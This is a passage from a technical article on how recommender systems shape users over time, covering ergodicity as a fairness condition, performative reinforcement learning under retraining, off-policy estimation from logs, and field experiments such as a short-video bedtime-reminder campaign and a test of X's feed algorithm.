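Articles from either side move this reader's opinion by the same rule, so the reinforcement comes from the recommender's record of her clicks rather than from her. As the record gets longer, each new click changes the click rates less, and a switch becomes less likely. A recommender can therefore keep a user in one pattern even if her opinions would readily change with a different feed.

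### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns what happens to a user who is already at an extreme. In the drift that Jiang and colleagues describe, another recommendation pushes her further out. Resets and an initial opinion both pull her back, more strongly the further she has moved. Dean and Morgenstern rule out unlimited growth by fixing the length of the preference arrow, so preferences can change direction but never become stronger. Whether the scale is bounded matters less than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues note that their results extend to interests on a bounded scale.

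The models also differ on the effect of exploration, which means showing items other than the apparent favourite to learn about the user. In Rossi and colleagues' model, exploration reduces the distortion of opinions but also reduces clicks. In Jiang and colleagues' model, it usually slows the drift, but it can speed it up by helping the recommender find the items in which the user's interest grows fastest. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study an algorithm that learns users' tastes as if they were fixed, although its recommendations pull those tastes towards the recommended items. They find that the algorithm can polarise users if it explores too little.

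A random feed also shifts the reader's opinion, halving it from 0.3 to 0.15 in the table above. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, keeping a user's preferences in place requires a mixture chosen for that user.

All these rules of change are assumed rather than estimated from people's measured preferences. The theorems reliably show what follows from each rule, but they can't show which rule fits real users, or whether different people follow different ones.

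### Ergodicity as a condition of fairness

A group of control theorists including Jakub Mareček and Robert Shorten treats independence from the starting point as a legal and ethical requirement. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes equal treatment, which concerns one pass through a feedback loop, from equal impact, which concerns the average over many passes.

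One example is a lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats them equally, but people with lower incomes may default more often on a loan of that size and then lose access to credit. Offering everyone three times their salary instead would treat them unequally, but more low-income borrowers might repay and build up a credit history.

Equal impact requires that each user's average outcome settle at a value that doesn't depend on initial conditions, and that this value be the same for everyone. Griggs, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Predictability and Fairness in the Interconnections of Ensembles*, call the first requirement unique ergodicity and treat the second as optional. Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing*, likewise describe predictability as a prerequisite for fairness. They add that researchers can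 trust simulations of an ergodic system. In the L and R example, by contrast, a single long simulation might show a user permanently in L without revealing that R exists.

To establish predictability, the group looks for a unique attractive invariant measure. An invariant measure extends the idea of a stationary distribution to systems whose states may be continuous, and it is attractive if the system converges to it from every starting point. One way to prove that such a measure exists is to show that two copies of the system, exposed to the same random events, move closer together on average. This works for two readers in Rossi and colleagues' model who have the same initial opinion and see the same articles, because the gap between their current opinions shrinks by 30% at each step. It fails in Dean and Morgenstern's model because two users on opposite sides of an item do not move closer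 together.

Griggs and colleagues prove that a class of two-sided markets has a unique invariant measure. They assume that participants' own states are stable, that every possible response has some minimum probability whatever the signal, and that these probabilities vary smoothly with the signal. They also assume that the controllers setting the signals are stable, so the effect of past errors fades.

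An integral controller violates the last condition. It adds up all past errors and bases its signal on the total, which helps it reach a target exactly. Fioravanti and others showed in 2019 that this kind of control can destroy ergodicity, according to Zhou and colleagues.

For example, suppose a news app wants 500 of its 1,000 users to read local news each day, and it can make local news more or less prominent. Half of the users read local news only when it is prominent. The other half find that pushy and read it only when it is less prominent. Either setting meets the target, so the error is zero and an integral controller leaves the setting alone. Which half reads local news then depends permanently on how prominent it was on the first day.

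A controller that gradually returned to a default setting would produce the same result from either starting point. But the same 500 people would read local news every day and the other 500 never would, so the outcome would be predictable but unequal.

These results don't apply directly to recommenders. The models assume that a controller broadcasts a common signal and responds to aggregate behaviour, whereas a recommender gives each user a different feed based on her own history. Retraining can also change the transition rules, so a proof for the old rules may no longer apply.

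### Equal averages can be bad ones

Ergodicity also sets no lower limit on how well users do. In the two-state example, the reverse of the myopic policy gets the fewest clicks of the four policies, yet it still gives every user the same long-run average.

In a more extreme case, topic R is removed and L is the only permanent topic. Every broad user eventually enters L and never leaves. The long-run shares are unique and do not depend on the starting point, so the chain is ergodic and satisfies equal impact even though every user is locked in. Ergodicity rules out permanent outcomes that differ between users, but all users can still get locked into the same one.

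Dependence on the starting point can be desirable. Dean and Morgenstern want people who start with different tastes to keep them, and a system that made all initial conditions irrelevant would erase those differences. A system can preserve tastes and still make initial circumstances irrelevant if lasting tastes count as fixed characteristics of a person, as the initial opinion does in Rossi and colleagues' model, and only temporary circumstances have to stop mattering. Different people may then have different long-run averages. Unique ergodicity allows this, but equal impact allows it only in a weaker version that compares people within the same class. Someone still has to decide which of a user's tastes are lasting.

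### Individuals can move while the population stays the same

Long-run shares can also hide a recommender's effect on individuals. If 1,000 users start evenly split between L and R, and each switches sides with probability 0.001 per session, the split will still be about even after 346 sessions, but about 250 users will be on the opposite side from where they started.

Now suppose that a recommender raises both probabilities to 0.01. After 346 sessions, about 500 people have interests on the opposite side from where they started, twice as many as with the original probabilities. The split remains about even, so a survey of the whole population would show no effect. This is the reverse of Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, in which the audience changed although nobody's tastes did.

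## What happens when the recommender retrains and creators adapt?

Every long-run share so far assumes a fixed policy. Real platforms keep retraining their models, so the stationary distribution of today's policy only shows where users would end up if retraining stopped today, and users may never reach it.

To get a Markov chain again, the modeller has to include in the state everything that affects the next step. That means users' interests, the model's parameters, the data for the next refit and, if creators respond to what the platform promotes, the supply of content. De Pasquale and colleagues describe users, recommender and creators as three coupled systems, each with an internal state that changes in response to the others' output. In their account, creators shift towards formats and topics that are known to get high engagement.

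If a recommender trains on everything since launch, its data grow at every step, so the full joint process has no stationary distribution, although the model's parameters may settle. Training on a sliding window of recent months avoids this problem, but the joint process can still fail to settle.

### A cycle of retraining

In the two-state example, suppose creators respond to the always-focused policy by making narrower material. Even the varied feed then contains more of it, and turns broad users narrow with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. Nothing else changes. The four policies have these long-run averages:

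| Policy | Clicks per session, normal supply | Clicks per session, narrow supply |
|---|---|---|
| Always varied | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| Myopic | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Always focused | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Reverse of myopic | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With normal supply, the always-focused policy gets the most clicks because it makes broad users narrow faster. With narrow supply, the varied feed does some of the narrowing itself while still getting 5 clicks from each broad user. Showing a broad user the focused feed now adds only 0.1 to her chance of turning narrow. Since a narrow user is worth 10 more clicks than a broad one, the platform would give up 2 clicks to gain an expected 1.

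A platform that retrains for average reward therefore switches to the myopic policy. Creators then return to their normal behavior, the always-focused policy again earns the highest average reward, and the platform switches back. No deterministic policy is stable, because the always-focused and myopic policies each create the environment in which the other earns more, and the remaining two never earn the most.

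If the platform retrains every month and creators take a month to respond, the cycle lasts four months. Daily users have almost settled by the end of each month, at these levels:

| Month | Policy | Supply | Narrow share | Clicks per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always focused | Normal | 75% | 6.75 |
| 2 | Always focused | Narrow | 75% | 6.75 |
| 3 | Myopic | Narrow | 67% | 7.00 |
| 4 | Myopic | Normal | 50% | 6.50 |

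The joint chain has a stationary distribution, with a quarter of the time in each row, but it is periodic and never converges. An analyst who evaluated the myopic policy in month 3 would forecast 7 clicks per session. The policy can't sustain that figure, because it depends on material that creators made for the previous policy.

### Stable policies and best policies

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a general framework for such cases. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy π changes the rewards and transition probabilities of the MDP itself. Write M(π) for the MDP that results, and V(π′, M(π)) for the value of a policy π′ in it. They define two kinds of solution:

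- A performatively stable policy π maximises V(π′, M(π)) over all π′, so it is optimal in the environment that its own deployment produces.
- A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π, M(π)), which is what the platform actually earns after the environment has responded.

Retraining can stop at a stable policy, which is one that the new data give no reason to change. But a stable policy may get less reward than the optimal one, as Mandal and colleagues show with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy picks *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always picking *b* is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Picking *a* with probability ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8, because using *a* increases the reward for *b*. Retraining can't settle on that mixture, since *b* has a higher reward than *a*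 whenever the policy uses *a*.

The same gap appears in the two-state example if creators respond gradually. Let θ be the fraction of broad users' sessions in which they see the focused feed, and let the varied feed turn them narrow with probability 0.1 + 0.1θ. At θ = 0.4 that probability is 0.14, and the myopic policy, the always-focused policy and any mixture of the two all average 6.75 clicks, so θ = 0.4 is stable. The platform would do slightly better at θ = 0.68, with 6.78 clicks. But once creators had adapted to θ = 0.68, the myopic policy would appear to average 6.88, so retraining would move the platform away from θ = 0.68.

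### When does retraining converge?

Retraining may never reach a stable policy, even when one exists. If the platform starts at θ = 0 and always switches to the best policy for the current environment, it alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 1 forever.

Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable solution exists if the environment responds smoothly. Their sensitivity assumption limits the response to a multiple of the change in the occupancy measure d, with one constant for rewards (ε_r) and another for transition probabilities (ε_p). To make retraining converge as well, they change its objective to

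Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²

The second term is a regulariser, which here penalises the recommender for concentrating on a few state-action pairs. The best policy then changes gradually as the environment changes, instead of jumping between extremes.

An average-reward version of this method stops the cycle in the two-state example. With λ = 2, successive retrainings set θ to 0, 50%, 12%, 40%, 19% and 35%, with θ settling towards 28%. The platform ends up with 6.71 clicks per session, slightly fewer than the 6.75 under the stable policy without the penalty. The regularised policy is only approximately stable for the original objective.

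The theorem guarantees convergence if λ exceeds

12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states. With two states, γ = 0.9 and rewards that don't respond to the policy, λ has to exceed about 3.4 million times ε_p. Unless transition probabilities hardly respond at all, such a large penalty would outweigh the clicks. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so retraining may converge with a much smaller λ. But the theorem gives a platform little help in choosing one.

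Mandal and colleagues extend the result to a learner that takes one small improvement step after each deployment, and to one that sees only a finite sample of data. That sample has to include alternatives to what the current policy shows. For example, under the always-focused policy nobody sees the varied feed, so the platform can't find out that the varied feed's effect has changed unless it keeps showing that feed to a few people.

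Some of the training data may also be fake. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) consider an attacker who can replace a fraction of the data with anything, for instance by creating fake accounts. They prove that retraining with a robust estimator still reaches an approximately stable policy, with an error proportional to the square root of that fraction. To halve this error, a platform has to remove three quarters of the fake data.

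### Environments that change slowly

In the original framework, the environment responds fully as soon as the platform deploys a policy. But users are likely to adapt gradually, so *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models an environment that depends on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. The paper assumes that the effect of past environments fades, so a policy deployed for long enough leads to the same limiting MDP from any starting point.

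The difference can fade slowly. If a tenth of what remains disappears each month, it takes 22 months for 90% of the difference to disappear. A platform that retrains monthly is then always fitting its policy to an environment that is still changing.

Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules. Repeated retraining updates the policy in every round. Delayed retraining waits several rounds before each update, so the environment has time to respond. Mixed delayed retraining also waits, but it combines data from several rounds instead of using only the last one. In their analysis, both delayed methods need fewer retrainings, and they can use less regularisation if the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. The mixed version needs fewer samples per round when the past matters a lot, and it converged fastest in their simulations.

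Waiting for supply to catch up before retraining helps only if the response is smooth enough. In the four-month cycle, a platform that waited and retrained every second month would still make the same switches in the same months.

### Stability without smoothness

Suppose supply abruptly becomes narrow when broad users see the focused feed in more than half of their sessions. Then no single policy is stable, even one that randomises between feeds, because the always-focused policy is best when that share is half or less and supply is normal, while the myopic policy is best when the share is higher and supply is narrow.

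*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) looks for stable mixtures of policies instead. The platform randomly draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more reward, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies created.

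In the example, the platform could toss a coin to decide whether broad users see the focused feed in 50% or 50.1% of sessions. Supply would be normal after one result and narrow after the other. The mixture averages 6.76 clicks, and no single policy would have received as much as 0.001 more across the two environments. But this works only if creators respond to each toss. Creators who plan months ahead would respond to the mixture as a whole, a case that Mandal leaves out.

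Global stability is not always possible, even with mixtures. Mandal therefore defines a weaker condition, local stability, under which no small change to the policies looks beneficial. Both definitions add up the advantage of a different policy in each state, but global stability weights states by how often the different policy would visit them, while local stability weights them by how often the deployed policies do. Weighting by the deployed policy's visits is also what made the forecast gain from the always-focused policy 0.5 clicks instead of 0.25.

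A ten-step game shows why the weights matter. At each step the player picks one of two actions, one safe and one that ends the game with probability 0.2. The player gets a reward only for completing all ten steps. The safe action is whichever one the deployed policy uses less. A mixture of two policies, each very close to a coin toss but leaning toward opposite actions, can be made arbitrarily close to locally stable. It survives each step with probability about 0.9, and all ten with probability about 0.35. Always picking the first action would survive for certain in one of the two environments these policies produce and with probability 0.11 in the other, an average of 0.55. The local test doesn't detect this improvement because it gives little weight to the late steps, which the deployed policies rarely reach. Mandal proves that in games of this kind, every mixture falls short of global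 stability by at least a fixed amount.

Local stability, by contrast, needs no assumption about how the environment responds. Mandal's algorithm updates the policy after each deployment by

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(η · w(s) · Q(s, a))

where η is the step size, w(s) is how often the deployed policy visits state s, and Q is the long-run value of the action. The stable mixture consists of all the policies deployed so far, with equal weight on each. The last one alone need not be stable.

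The upper bound on the distance from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments, which can be very slow. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 83/√T, while the largest possible discounted reward is 10. Bringing the bound below 1 takes about 7,000 deployments, or 19 years of daily retraining, though actual convergence may be faster.

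For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities in every environment stay within a distance ε_P of some reference, however abruptly they change within that range. This is weaker than the 2023 smoothness assumption. A variant of the algorithm without the weights w(s) converges to within γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, ε_P is 0.1 and this bound is 90, nine times the largest possible reward, so the guarantee is too loose to be informative there.

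The paper also proves a lower bound, proportional to γε_P/(1 − γ), for learners that observe only the results of the policies they deploy. The theorem covers only learners with limited data (at most 83 recorded trajectories when there are 20 actions and ε_P = 0.1), although Mandal concludes from it that a floor is unavoidable. A smaller floor, proportional to ε_P², holds regardless of how much data the learner has.

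Creators also learn, since they adjust what they make to what gets views. When Mandal models several learners as players in one game, the guarantee of local stability still holds. But global stability can fail with only two players, even if the players' policies never change the rules of the game.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

The theorems concern small MDPs with known states. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners using eight standard recommenders over 24 months, and retrained the recommenders at the end of every month. They set the adoption rate to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1 in each run, and users who took a recommendation picked from a list of 20 items.

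The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few. The individual version covers only items the person has consumed at least once, so someone who buys two products once each scores 0, while someone who buys nine products once each and a tenth 11 times scores 0.45 and counts as less diverse. The collective version covers total consumption of every item in the catalogue.

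In the Amazon simulations, greater use of recommendations concentrated total demand. With the SpectralCF recommender, the collective Gini coefficient ended at 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everyone always did. With three of the eight recommenders, full adoption more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchase histories. The effects on Last.fm were much smaller, and a simple method that recommends items similar to past choices brought new listeners to niche artists. Concentration rose more slowly as the runs went on, which suggests it was approaching a limit, but two years is too short to be sure.

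Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent gain in individual diversity from following recommendations illusory, because individual diversity fell within every run. But it fell along a similar path when the adoption rate was zero and recommendations influenced no one. The decline must therefore have another source, such as the rule for independent choices or the way repeat purchases accumulate in the Gini coefficient. Comparing runs with different adoption rates gives a better estimate of what recommendations do within the simulation. In that comparison, recommendations made each person's consumption much more even on Last.fm but only slightly more even on Amazon.

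More even consumption doesn't have to mean more exploration. On Last.fm, SpectralCF mostly redistributed people's listening among artists they already knew.

### Correcting the data

Retraining can mislead a recommender even if users' tastes never change, because people mostly rate what it shows them. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give the example of two people who like drama, one of whom also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the recommender starts with drama, both rate it highly, so the recommender shows them more drama and wrongly infers that their tastes are the same.

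Their remedy weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the recommender would show that item to that user. The platform can calculate this probability because the recommendation depends on past data only through the model's previous parameters. Suppose a platform has 500 fans of an item, 80% of whom would like it, and 500 other users, 20% of whom would. The recommender shows the item to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and collects 370 likes from 500 people, a rate of 74%. Dividing the counts of likes and of people shown the item by 0.9 for the fans and 0.1 for the others gives 500 likes from 1,000 people, the true rate of 50%.

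This fails if some probabilities are zero, for instance because the platform never recommends the same item twice to the same person. In that case the method, called causal adjustment for feedback loops, uses responses from other times when the recommendation was possible. This works only if responses stay the same over time and one recommendation doesn't affect the ratings of other items or users in the same step.

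Krauth and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, one built from MovieLens film ratings. They compared it with ordinary retraining and with a model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items, which has no feedback-loop bias. The method made predictions more accurate than ordinary retraining. Where the feedback loop had made users' recommendations more similar, the method also reduced that similarity.

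The method breaks only the loop between recommendations and the model's estimates. In its causal graph, users' true preferences affect their ratings, but recommendations never affect those preferences. Krauth and colleagues suggest an extension in which tastes change over time, but past recommendations still don't affect present tastes. In the two-state example, the adjustment could give the platform an accurate estimate of how broad and narrow users respond to each feed. A patient recommender with that estimate would still show broad users the focused feed, and three quarters of them would end up narrow.

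## How can long-run effects on real users be measured, and what has been found?

The two-state example specified its transition probabilities, so calculating a policy's long-run effects took only arithmetic. A platform has to estimate those probabilities from its logs, which record how users behaved under the policy it was running at the time.

Suppose that policy was the myopic one. The logs then contain broad users with varied feeds and narrow users with focused feeds, but no broad users with focused feeds. A broad user's chance of turning narrow after a focused feed might be 0.3 or 0.02. The always-focused policy would lead to 75% narrow users in the first case and 17% in the second. The logs would fit both possibilities equally well, even if they covered a billion sessions.

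Logs from a partly random policy are more useful, but they can still give a wrong estimate of long-run clicks. Suppose the platform has long chosen every feed by tossing a fair coin. Users in either state then change with probability 0.2 per session, so half of them are narrow. In sessions with a focused feed, broad users click 3 times and narrow users 8 times, an average of 5.5. This average is correct for the first session after a switch to the always-focused policy, but it is too low for the long run, because three quarters of users will then be narrow and the average will be 6.75.

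### Reweighting states as well as actions

The standard correction multiplies probability ratios over a user's whole history, and it soon becomes unusable as the number of sessions grows. If a coin toss chose the feed in each logged session, only about one 20-session history in a million would consist entirely of focused feeds, and each such history would get a weight of about a million.

In 2018 Qiang Liu and colleagues proposed weighting single sessions instead of whole histories. Each session gets two weights. The weight for the action, ρ(s, a), is the new policy's probability of choosing it divided by the old policy's. The weight for the state is

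w(s) = d_new(s) / d_old(s)

where d_old and d_new are the stationary distributions of the two policies. Nobody knows d_new in advance, but the stationarity condition d = dP implies an equation that involves only the logs and the weights:

average of [w(s) · ρ(s, a) − w(s′)] · f(s′) = 0

The average runs over all recorded moves from a state s to a state s′ after an action a, and the equation has to hold for every function f. To see why, let f equal 1 in one state and 0 in all others. Under the new policy, the first term is then the total flow into that state, and the second is the state's share. The two are equal in a stationary distribution.

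In the coin-toss logs, each combination of state and feed accounts for a quarter of sessions. For the always-focused policy, ρ is 2 for a focused feed and 0 for a varied one. If f picks out the narrow state, the equation becomes

0.25 · w(B) · 2 · 0.3 + 0.25 · w(N) · 2 · 0.9 = 0.5 · w(N)

so w(N) is three times w(B). The state weights have to average 1 over the logs, which makes them 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying the clicks in each session by both weights and averaging gives 6.75, the correct long-run figure. No session gets a weight above 3, however long the horizon. With millions of states, an analyst represents w by a neural network or another flexible function and looks for the version that comes closest to satisfying the equation for many choices of f.

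DICE (distribution correction estimation) methods began with DualDICE in 2019. DualDICE estimates the combined weight of each state-action pair directly, so the analyst doesn't need to know the old policy's probabilities. This helps when a platform's logs come from dozens of successive models.

All these methods need coverage, meaning that the logs must include every state-action pair that the new policy would use. Logs from the myopic policy don't include all the pairs that the always-focused policy would use. Many recommenders show only the items with the highest scores, so their logs are missing large parts of what they could have shown.

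The logs must also record the state. If the platform doesn't know which users are broad and which are narrow, it must treat them all as being in the same state. The state weight is then 1 for everyone, and the estimate returns to 5.5 clicks.

Rawat distinguishes between using off-policy data and drawing causal conclusions from them. Data are off-policy when one rule generated them and the analyst wants to study another. To conclude what the other rule would have caused, the analyst must also assume that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the recommendation and what happened next. Suppose editors promote political stories in the week before an election, and the logs omit their decisions. Users would become more interested in politics that week anyway, but the analyst would attribute the whole increase to the stories.

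### When users differ

Complete coverage and perfectly recorded states aren't enough if the analyst assumes that all users behave alike. Suppose that 1,000 users all start broad and the policy never changes. Half of them turn narrow with probability 0.1 per session and turn broad again with probability 0.3. For the other half, the probabilities are reversed. In the long run, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are narrow, or 50% of all users.

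An analyst who doesn't know about the groups watches two sessions. After the first session, 50 people in the first group and 150 in the second turn narrow, so the chance of leaving the broad state seems to be 0.2. After the second session, 15 of these people from each group turn broad again, or 30 out of 200, so the chance of leaving the narrow state seems to be 0.15. These two figures give a long-run narrow share of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or 57%.

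The forecast is too high because the first people to turn narrow are mostly those who also tend to stay narrow. A quick check would miss the mistake because the early predictions are close to the true values. The pooled chain predicts that 33% of people will be narrow in the second session and 41% in the third, while the true shares are 32% and 39%.

With a longer record, once both groups have settled, the pooled probability of leaving is 0.15 in each direction, which gives the correct overall share of 50%. But the pooled probabilities still suggest that each user spends half of their time narrow, when none does. Estimating probabilities separately for each person or group fixes this, but requires much more data per user.

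### Long experiments and early substitutes

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, because the platform can run the new policy on some users and measure what happens to them. But the experiment has to run for as long as the effect takes to develop, and few do. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, explains that even an ordinary test risks losing revenue and may require several teams to modify a large software system. Researchers can observe happiness and the quality of content only through proxies such as clicks and ratings, and usually only the company's own researchers have access to those.

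Many companies look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the long-run outcome. A surrogate is valid if the new policy affects the long-run outcome only through the surrogate, and if the relationship between the two is the same in the experiment as in the older data used to estimate it. Correlation alone isn't enough. For example, saving items preceded more frequent visits among Pinterest's occasional users, but a recommender could get people to save more without bringing them back more often.

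Suppose the platform stops the earlier trial of the always-focused policy against the myopic one after four sessions. Users given the always-focused policy have clicked 24.3 times on average, against 26 in the control group, an apparent loss of 1.7 clicks. But 72% of them are now narrow, against 50% of the control group. Older data from the myopic policy would suggest that each additional narrow user adds 15 clicks. At that rate, the extra 22 percentage points add 3.3 clicks per user, which turns the loss into a gain of about 1.5.

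That figure is the value of a four-session burst, after which everyone goes back to the myopic feed. The platform can't learn from the older data how "narrow" users would respond to a permanent change of policy. The calculation fails if the focused feed also wears people out in a way that "broad" and "narrow" don't capture.

### Do public datasets contain long-run effects?

Researchers outside the platforms usually work with public records of film ratings. In *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022) asked whether such records contain long-run effects that an algorithm could learn. They used four standard datasets: EachMovie, two versions of MovieLens, and Netflix. For each one, they trained a model to imitate users' ratings, then let several recommenders make 40 recommendations in a row to the simulated users.

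A myopic recommender had the best average on three of the four datasets and came a close second on the smaller MovieLens set. The margins were small, with an average of 4.69 on Netflix compared with 4.66 for the best reinforcement learner. More tellingly, the reinforcement learners got gradually worse as Lee and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0 to 0.99.

They also searched for good sequences of 40 recommendations, keeping the ten best partial sequences at each step. Always taking the best next film achieved 98.4% of the search's result on the smaller MovieLens set and at least 99.6% on the others. This comparison gives only a rough estimate of what planning could gain, because the search drops any sequence that falls too far behind early on, as the always-focused policy does in the two-state example.

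The simulated users are also modelled from ratings, so they can show only long-run effects that appear in ratings. A rating records a person's response to one film, not whether they came back the following month. The finding is therefore no evidence about whether recommendations change people, but it does undermine claims of long-run benefits based on these datasets. Lee and colleagues reasonably ask that papers making such claims include a myopic recommender for comparison.

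### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

The clearest field evidence on the feedback loop itself comes from a bedtime-reminder campaign that went wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment with these reminders on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos that a typical user gets in a day.

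Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. They found no effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control.

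Most of the treatment group never saw a reminder, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the group average. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminder raised their night use by 93%. The baseline for that percentage is an average that includes people who sleep through the night. Those who received a reminder were awake and on the app, so the rise was probably smaller relative to their own habits.

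After the bonus ended, night use in the treatment group remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for eight weeks. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned during the campaign. If it underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows that person any, so it gets few clicks that could correct the estimate. With the bonus, it showed celebrity videos to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen them. Their responses became training data, and the recommender kept using what it had learned from them after the campaign ended.

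The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the following eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher in the treatment group (roughly 4.07% of the feed instead of 3.92%), anime's share was 2.5% higher, and books' share was 2.4% lower. Across 38 categories, those most associated with celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. If the videos had worked like advertisements for celebrities, this improvement should have been related to celebrity content, but it showed no clear relation.

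This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the company could inspect the recommender before and after. Luo and colleagues concede that the reminders might have made people more attached to the app in general. The recommender also uses the time of day, so some of the shift towards games and anime could have come from people watching more at night. Their theory predicts the largest change in feeds among people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to be statistically significant.

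### Why effects may not wash out

Many experiments include a washout period, during which everyone gets the same treatment again so that earlier effects can fade. This works well in the two-state example. Under the myopic policy, the difference between two groups of users shrinks by a fifth per session, leaving about 1% after 20 sessions. An experimenter could reuse the same people after three weeks.

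That calculation assumes the recommender treats both groups alike after the experiment ends. In the sleep-reminder campaign, both groups went back to the same ranking formula, but the recommender now had different data about them, so it gave them different feeds. Waiting removes this difference only if newer data gradually outweigh the old.

It also complicates the test that zdgroff proposed, in which a randomly chosen group uses a recommender for a while and everyone then moves to the same environment. A lasting difference could come from a change in the people or in the recommender. A platform could tell these apart by withholding the campaign's data from the recommender for a random half of the treated users. If night use stayed high in both halves, people's habits would have changed. If it stayed high only in the half whose data the recommender could use, the recommender would be the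 cause.

The treatment may also affect the control group. Recommenders learn from everyone's behaviour, so what treated users watch can change what other people see. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the two groups more alike and their estimates of the effect too low. They expect the bias to be small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group. It could be much larger in a test that covered half of the platform.

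### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured what people thought as well as what they viewed, whereas the sleep-reminder study measured only what they watched. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed that showed only posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on for some people and turning it off for others.

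Turning the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policies and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions. Neither switch affected people's party identification or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

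Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% of all posts against 15%) and more posts from political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds, which they weren't using, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

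In a Markov chain model, the accounts a person follows are part of the state, and people rarely leave a state they entered by following someone. The algorithm makes people more likely to enter such a state, so turning it off lowers that chance but has little effect on people already there. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm shaped people's opinions earlier. This may be why a large study during the 2020 US election, which moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, found no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

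The evidence for this explanation comes from a fairly small sample. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and the researchers could see which accounts 556 of them followed. People who choose that feed may also respond differently from those who keep the default. The asymmetry remained after the sample was reweighted to match the two groups on age, education and similar traits, but the groups may still differ in personality.

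*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides separate evidence that following creators can change opinions. An experiment during the 2024 US election campaign encouraged young adults to follow five assigned video creators. Paying people to start following progressive-minded creators and answer quizzes about them shifted their policy attitudes to the left. The experiment changed whom people followed rather than how a feed ranked posts, so it tests only the second half of Gauthier and colleagues' explanation.

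### Six months of re-ranked feeds

The longest of the recent experiments didn't need the platforms' cooperation. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension rearranged, replaced or added posts before they appeared, using one of five methods, such as ranking compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher or inserting news from reliable outlets. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group whose feeds were unchanged.

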